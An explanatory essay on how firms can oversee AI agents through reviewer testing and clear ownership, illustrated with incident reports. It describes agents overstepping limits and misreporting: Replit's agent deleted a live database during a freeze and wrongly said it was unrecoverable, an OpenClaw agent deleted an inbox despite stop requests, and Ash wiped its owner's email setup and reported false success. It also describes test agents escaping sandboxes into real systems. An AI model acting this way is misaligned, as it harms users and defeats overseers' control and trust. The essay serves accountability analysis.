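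Suppose the accounts-payable agent sends its manager this summary: "Invoice for £3,840 matches the order and the delivery record. Recommend payment." But the agent has matched the invoice to another supplier's delivery. The summary would read the same if the match were correct, so the manager cannot detect the error by reading it. If 4% of such summaries are wrong before approval, about 4% will still be wrong afterwards. Approval only adds the manager's signature, which makes the records look more reliable than they are.

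A manager's review can help when the manager knows something the agent doesn't, such as that the supplier went out of business last month. But the retailer can't count on that for every invoice.

Opening an invoice, its order and the warehouse's record takes about six minutes, so checking 75 randomly chosen invoices takes the manager seven and a half hours. If the true error rate is 4%, the chance of finding at least one error is about 95%. The check will find only three errors on average, so the manager then has to find out what caused them and look for the same fault in the other invoices.

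COSO expects firms that rely on AI to document the prompt, settings and model version, explain how they chose their samples and resolved exceptions, and keep enough evidence to show that the control worked. Assurance then comes from testing the system, and a firm that has only a manager's approval has neither tested the AI nor checked its work.

### Writing a request that someone can judge

Reviewers do better work if the request contains what they need. IMDA recommends short requests that make the risk clear, rather than long logs. At Tencent, the Chinese technology company, a coding agent explains complicated commands in plain language, including any side effects. The agent can read files without approval, while permission to edit them lasts for one session. If a command looks suspicious, the agent has to ask again, even if the user has already approved that type.

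For a large invoice, the retailer's request might read: "Pay £6,400 to a new supplier. The order was for £5,900. The warehouse confirmed delivery on Tuesday. The bank sends the money at 10 a.m. tomorrow, and the retailer may be unable to recover it." The software should take these facts directly from the order, delivery and payment systems, because an agent that supplied its own explanations could talk the reviewer into a bad decision. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from what its checking model sees for the same reason.

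The reviewer also needs more options than yes and no. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that let people edit an action before approving it, so the reviewer could reduce the payment to £5,900. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests requiring a written reason. This is partly meant to slow reviewers down, but those who have to write 100 reasons a day will soon start reusing the same one.

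A refusal has to cover the agent's goal as well as its method. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) had refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route. If the reviewer refuses the £6,400 payment, the software should block every payment to that supplier until a person lifts the block. Anthropic's system stops and turns to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, and the retailer could pause its agent in the same way.

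### Testing the reviewers

IMDA advises firms to audit human oversight regularly by tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions, how long they take to respond, and which reviewers' decisions differ sharply from everyone else's. COSO adds the size of the exception queue and the time staff take to clear it. A useful audit also needs planted errors to test whether reviewers catch them, and a maximum load for each reviewer.

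| Measure | How the retailer could use it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Replace 2 of the 100 daily requests with faulty ones that the system cannot carry out | Obvious errors flatter the reviewer |
| Time spent | Look for decisions that took under 30 seconds when a proper check takes three minutes | A request left open over lunch looks like careful work |
| Override rate | Compare reviewers who receive randomly assigned requests | A good agent also produces few overrides |
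| Queue length | Record the number of requests waiting each evening and the age of the oldest | A reviewer can empty the queue by approving everything |
| Load | Count the requests each person decides in a day and without a break | Ten hard cases can take longer than 50 easy ones |

The override rate is the easiest of these to collect and the easiest to misread. If 3% of requests are wrong, one reviewer could reject exactly those requests while another approves them and rejects the same number of correct ones. Both would have the same override rate, and the organization could tell which reviewer is better only by planting errors and checking who catches them.

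At two a day, the retailer plants 40 errors in 20 working days. If a reviewer catches 36, the best estimate of the catch rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 77% and 96%. Judging one person with confidence takes several months, though judging a team takes less time. The retailer should tell reviewers that it plants errors, and first use the results to change the workload and the requests. Staff who expect punishment for each miss will protect themselves by rejecting far too much.

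The retailer can use the same test to set each reviewer's maximum load. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of planted errors when they decide 50 requests a day, but 70% when they decide 100. If the retailer needs them to catch 85%, it has to divide the 100 daily requests between two people, who will each spend two and a half hours a day on them. Rotating the work would also give each reviewer time for less tedious tasks.

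Even a well-chosen limit will fail if nothing happens when the agents exceed it. If a price rise increases requests from 100 to 140 a day and the reviewers can handle only 100, 200 requests will be waiting after five days, or ten hours of work. The retailer should therefore have the software slow the agents down when the queue reaches a set length. Asking the reviewers to speed up instead will shorten the queue, but they will catch fewer errors.

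IMDA also wants reviewers to have expertise in the work and training in how agents typically fail. The recruitment software company X0PA, one of its case studies, teaches users that its agents can misread unusual career paths. For accounts payable, the training could be a review of last month's missed errors, which costs little and stays up to date.

### Green's criticism

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, thinks rules that require human oversight can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't perform the oversight the policies require. He also argued that because the policies appear to solve the problem, they create a false sense of security and make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms.

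Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency that wants to use an algorithm. The agency would first have to justify using one at all and show evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency proposes. The public could then review the justification and evidence before the agency went ahead.

His argument applies even more strongly to AI agents, because he was mostly writing about algorithms that advise an official on one decision at a time. A company could point to a person who approves every payment, satisfy its auditors and perhaps a regulator, and use an agent it would never have dared to run without that person. If the reviewer catches 13.6% of dangerous actions, the company has taken on the agent's risks with very little protection, and it can blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

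The best reply is that the evidence counts mainly against having a person approve a long series of similar requests. Under other kinds of oversight, people rejected 39% of plans, and senior accountants stepped in when the software was unsure. Firms can also measure whether their reviewers catch errors, which many of the policies Green criticized never required. If a firm removed people altogether, it would depend on automated checks that also miss dangerous actions, and no one would be there to notice kinds of errors the designers hadn't anticipated.

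This reply works only for firms that run the tests and act on bad results, so anyone who makes it accepts much of what Green asks for. Before the agent starts, the retailer could write down that its reviewers must catch at least 85% of planted errors in payments above £2,000. If they catch only 60%, it could try sending them fewer requests or better ones. If that doesn't help, the agent should lose its permission to prepare those payments, because the retailer granted it on the assumption that someone would be checking.

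## Incidents in which accountability broke down

In the following cases, people and companies discovered only after an agent had done damage that nobody was really checking it. A firm can discover this earlier by testing its reviewers. The cases can be compared by asking who owned the agent, who authorized what it did, which duties it combined, who could see the action and stop it, and who answered for it later. Some of the answers are not public, and the owner of the AI tool in the most expensive incident is still unknown.

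### The Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database covering more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, although Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. The agent also told him that Replit's rollback function would not restore the data, but Lemkin recovered it.

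Lemkin was the closest to an owner the agent had, since he gave it its tasks. Nobody authorized the deletion. Lemkin had forbidden it, but apparently only in an instruction to the agent, which still had access to the live data. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a post on a University of Alicante blog, quotes a *Fast Company* article explaining that Lemkin had built the app entirely on Replit, using its database and agent. Replit was therefore in the best position to keep the agent away from live data, and it could do so for every customer at once. It began doing so after the incident, when its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced the automatic separation of development databases from live ones.

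The same agent could write code, change live data and advise the user on whether the data was lost for good. Lemkin told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged that advice. He could have checked it without asking the agent, because Replit's documentation, quoted in The Stack, described a rollback that also reversed database changes.

Masad responded within days and said the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible". According to NDTV, he also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. None of this coverage names anyone at Replit responsible for keeping the agent out of live databases before July, so it is unclear whether anyone had that responsibility.

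### The deleted inbox

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she was using OpenClaw, an open-source program for running an AI agent on one's own computer, to tidy her email. In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), Yue explains that she told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software had to condense the agent's earlier context, and her instruction was lost.

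A screenshot of the conversation shows Yue asking at 6:00 p.m. what the agent was doing. She told it to stop three times over the next three minutes, but it kept deleting. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer.

Yue owned the agent, configured it, set its limit, lost the emails and answered for what happened. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the inbox was her personal one, and she admitted to a rookie mistake caused by complacency. There was arguably no accountability gap, since she was at the keyboard and could have prevented the damage.

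Yue could not stop the agent from where she was. Readers later told her that OpenClaw has a built-in command, a plain "stop", which none of her messages had used. Because she learned of it only afterwards, she was little better off than if it had not existed. The agent also both proposed deletions and carried them out, and only a sentence in a chat separated the two duties.

### An approval from the wrong person

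The next case comes from an experiment, so its record is unusually complete. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on OpenClaw and invited AI researchers to try to break them. Twenty took part over two weeks. Four of the agents used the language model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, memory that lasted between conversations, and almost no limits on the commands it could run. The agents communicated by email and on the chat service Discord. Each had an owner with administrative control, and the study calls everyone else a non-owner.

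Natalie, a researcher who did not own the agent Ash, gave it a fictional password to keep secret, then asked it to delete the email that contained the password. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email. When Natalie pressed, it offered to reset the entire email account. She approved, Ash asked again, and she approved again. Ash then wiped its email setup and reported success. Its owner, Chris, had to reinstall everything by hand.

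The agent deleted only the local setup, although the paper sometimes calls this the destruction of a mail server. Chris could still see the email in the mailbox at the mail provider, so the agent had disabled its owner's tool without deleting the secret.

Ash asked for confirmation twice before taking a drastic step, but it asked the person who wanted the deletion instead of the person who owned the account. A log would show two approvals, so a reviewer who only counted approvals would find nothing wrong. Ash also chose the method, carried it out and reported the result, so Chris had no independent evidence of what had happened until he looked in the mailbox himself.

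Ash was not unusual, as the agents carried out most of the non-owners' requests. One non-owner received a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. The agents refused some requests, and the paper describes several attacks that failed. Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate how often agents fail, since a single counterexample is enough to establish a weakness. They had also given the agents far more freedom than a sensible firm would.

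When an agent gives private data to a stranger, the study leaves open whether responsibility should fall on the person who asked for the data or on whoever built the agent without enough safeguards. A firm can settle this more easily than a court. It can hold the agent's owner responsible for letting the agent take orders from strangers, and hold employees responsible for any improper requests they make.

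### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blames a North Korean group, which North Korea denies. According to Binance's own incident report, summarized in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), attackers compromised one engineer's computer in June and another's in September. On 20 October, they used a compromised computer and an internal AI tool to take control of the systems of two developers who worked on Binance's cryptocurrency wallets.

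The published accounts do not identify the AI tool's owner, purpose or permissions, which leaves most of the five questions about it unanswered. Governance staff told Elsayed and Jones that agents in large companies usually run with the access of whoever created them, so anyone who takes over an agent can gain all of its creator's access. Something similar may have happened at Binance, but nobody has publicly confirmed it.

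No account suggests anyone at Binance authorized the transfers. The attackers worked from one developer's computer with credentials stolen from the other, so the logs may well contain the names of two employees who did nothing wrong that day. A person familiar with the theft told Reuters only a limited number of engineers had direct access to the wallets. Limiting access is sensible, but it does not separate the duties of those who have it. It is not publicly known whether a large transfer needed a second person's approval.

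*Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Korea Times, describes how Binance tried to stop the theft. An internal alert about large transfers prompted an investigation, and Binance moved to suspend withdrawals, but that could not stop every transfer. The company had to devise new procedures for revoking authorizations during the attack, which slowed its response, and the last unauthorized transfer came nearly four hours after the first. Binance froze about $2.85 billion of the assets, or 45%. Someone should have been responsible for preparing and rehearsing the revocation procedures beforehand, but either the job was never assigned or whoever had it did not do it.

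Binance apologized and promised to repay its customers. It also rebuilt systems and retired the affected engineers' credentials, according to Cabral (2026) in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn*. Binance therefore answered for the incident as an organization, which is probably enough for a customer who gets the money back. But the board can't learn from that response who should have limited what the AI tool could reach.

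### Agents that left their test environments

AI developers test how well their models can hack by having agents attack simulated targets. In 2026, agents from several developers reached real organizations' systems during such tests. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) compares the incidents, relying mostly on reports by the companies involved, and does not claim to be an independent forensic investigation.

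OpenAI had two warnings before agents broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, between 10 and 13 July. By 26 May, an internal team had noticed agents leaving messages for one another on a shared service and using internet access they were not supposed to have. On 27 June, monitoring detected further suspicious activity, but OpenAI did not stop the evaluation. After an outage, staff removed the compromised system, revoked its credentials and resumed the tests before anyone had connected the warnings. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

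OpenAI evidently had people who watched the agents and people who repaired systems. It is less clear whether anyone had both the duty to consider all the warnings together and the authority to halt the tests. Raftari does not identify such a person, and the paper lists "detection without decisive escalation" among the failures.

Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July after reviewing 141,006 test sessions. The agents had live internet access from the start in an outside company's test environment, although their instructions described an offline simulation. In one incident, a model published a malicious software package to a public index that programmers worldwide use. The supplier ran the environment and Anthropic ran the models, so each might have assumed that the other had checked the connection. Who was supposed to check it is not public.

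Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models. On 9 September it disclosed a fourth incident, from January. The first review had missed this incident because it left out some sessions. Anthropic then brought in METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, to investigate independently. This was an improvement because until then the company had been both the actor and the forum judging it.

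Google's Gemini also accessed three real organizations during a supplier's test in May. Google said the model stopped each time and the organizations had been notified. But the public only learned of it from news reports in September, reportedly because Google had judged that the organizations suffered no damage. Google had an interest in reaching that judgment, though it may have been correct.

The European Commission has since become a possible forum for OpenAI and Anthropic. By mid-October it had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Since August the EU AI Act has allowed it to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict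 their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts such tests outside the Act. If they are right, the Commission can ask questions but not impose consequences, so the companies would not be accountable to it in Bovens's sense.

### Which gaps recur

| Case | Who owned the agent | Who authorized the action | Duties the agent combined | Who could see and stop it | Who answered |
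|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Lemkin directed it; Replit controlled the platform | Nobody; Lemkin had forbidden changes | Writing code, changing live data, advising on recovery | Lemkin found out afterwards | Replit's chief executive |
| OpenClaw | Yue | Nobody; Yue had asked only for suggestions | Proposing and carrying out deletions | Yue saw it, but had to reach her computer | Yue |
| Agents of Chaos | Chris | Natalie, who had no authority | Choosing, carrying out and reporting the reset | Chris found out afterwards | Chris repaired it; the researchers published it |
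| Binance | Not public | Nobody at Binance, on the published accounts | Not public | Binance saw the transfers; the last came nearly four hours after the first | The company |
| OpenAI | The company; no individual named | OpenAI approved the tests, not the break-in | Not public | Staff saw warnings in May and June, but the tests went on | The company |
| Anthropic | The company; no individual named | Anthropic approved the tests, not the access to real systems | Not public | Not public | The company, later with an outside investigator |

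In all six cases, nobody with the authority to approve the harmful action did so. This partly reflects how the cases came to light, because a properly approved action would probably not have become known as an AI incident.

In the Yue, Binance and OpenAI incidents, people saw a problem but could not, or did not, stop it. The agents involved had almost nothing else in common. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Reid and colleagues cite, found that agents pose distinctive risks because people have fewer opportunities to step in when something goes wrong. People had an opportunity in these three cases, but they lacked a way to stop the agent remotely, a prepared procedure or a decision to halt. The remedy these cases support best is to assign the authority to stop an agent and rehearse using it.

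Agents also reported on their own work. Replit's agent gave false advice about recovering the data, and Ash reported success while the secret was still in the mailbox. Lemkin and Chris both learned the truth by looking at the data themselves, which is the practical argument for separating the duty of doing the work from the duty of checking it.

It is harder to show that an owner was missing. Yue and Chris were clearly owners. The larger companies have not named an owner, but they may know who it was. In every case someone also answered for the incident, usually a chief executive or the company as a whole. Any gap in accountability seems to have come before the incident, when a particular person should have had the job of preventing the damage.

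### Were these ordinary engineering failures?

A sceptic could reply that these were security and engineering failures, and that no ownership chart would have prevented them. Software teams were separating development and live databases, and thieves were stealing credentials, long before AI agents existed. The Jerusalem Post reported in November 2026 that the security executive Ori Segal considered the AI tool the only new element in the Binance theft, since the other steps needed no AI. Even people who work in governance want technical barriers. In the survey of 370 executives that Elsayed and Jones used, 80.2% rated automatic safeguards that block agents as critical or highly critical, compared with 76.1% for audit trails.

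One way to test the sceptic's view is to imagine each case with a competent named owner and the same technology, and then with better technology and no owner. Yue's inbox had a competent owner, but she still lost her emails. Software that refused to delete anything without her confirmation would have saved them, whoever owned the agent. Ash also had an owner, but needed a program that checked who was making requests. Separate databases would have protected Lemkin's data even without a named owner. A named owner for Binance's AI tool would not have kept malicious software off the engineers' computers, but might have limited what the tool could access from those computers.

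The sceptic is mostly right about how the damage started, but that doesn't explain why a well-known precaution was missing. Replit could have separated the databases before July 2025 as easily as it did afterwards. Perhaps nobody had the duty to ask for this, or perhaps somebody asked and the company had other priorities. Only the first would be a failure of ownership, and the public record doesn't show which happened.

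The OpenAI case is the hardest one for the sceptic to explain. OpenAI's monitoring worked in May and again in June. Better monitoring would have sent more warnings to people who, as far as the record shows, had no clear duty to act on them. Those warnings look more obvious in hindsight than they were at the time, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe systems. Someone with full authority might have let the tests continue, but that person would have had to make a decision and could have been asked to explain it. Binance's slow response supports the same conclusion, because the company received an alert but had no procedure for responding to it.

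These cases suggest that clear responsibility affects how long a failure lasts more than whether it begins. It also gives somebody a reason to install the technical barrier before it is needed, although this benefit is harder to see because prevented failures are rarely reported.

### What the public cases leave out

The way these cases became public limits what we can conclude from counting their gaps. Lemkin described his case in a series of social media posts. Yue's job title attracted journalists to hers. Binance could hardly have hidden the loss of $6.3 billion. Newspapers will not report on an agent that overpays a supplier by £40 every week, and its owner may never notice the error.

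This probably explains why well-documented cases from ordinary finance and customer service are hard to find. The company with the generous refund agent is anonymous, and PwC's account of excessive sales commissions may be hypothetical. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* produced a public ruling but little evidence about the chatbot. OECD's *AI-Assisted Commit Enables North Korean Malware Attack on Crypto Trading Agent* (2026) describes a case closer to finance, in which an AI model helped write a code change that brought malicious software into a trading agent. An investigator would first ask who approved the change, but the short summary doesn't include that information.

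The entry comes from a public monitor of AI incidents run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization. The summaries are AI-generated, and the OECD warns that they do not represent its official views. The warning is justified, since OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to permanent data loss, although Lemkin got his data back. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of Yue's emails, while the AI Incident Database, a separate public collection, lists the case as a reported attempt to delete them and links to a single report. A researcher who counted incidents from such entries would count some of these mistakes too.

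After Replit's agent deleted data, it wrote that it had "panicked" and, when asked, rated the disaster 95 out of 100, according to Tom's Hardware. Like any explanation an agent produces afterwards, these statements are not evidence of what caused the deletion.

Most cases also lack a count of how often agents did similar work without trouble. Anthropic's review is an exception, with three incidents in 141,006 sessions, or about one in 47,000. But that rate omits the fourth incident, which was in sessions the review had left out, and it doesn't show how many of the sessions had a live internet connection. Reid and colleagues note that researchers often disagree even about how to measure the failure rate of single agents.

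A gap that recurs across incidents can look like their cause when it is just as common at firms without incidents. Suppose 1,000 firms use agents, 700 of them have no working owner for any agent, and 1% of firms have a serious incident whether or not they have owners. On average, seven of the ten incidents will be at firms without owners. Owners make no difference in this example, but anyone who studied only those ten incidents would probably conclude that missing owners cause them. To tell whether missing owners matter, a researcher would also need to study firms that had no incident.

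Few outsiders can collect such data, but a firm can collect some of its own. If the retailer's payment system blocks 30 payments in a month, the head of accounts payable can ask the five questions about every blocked payment, including the unremarkable ones. The retailer also knows that the agent prepared about 1,600 payments that month, so it can calculate the share that were blocked.
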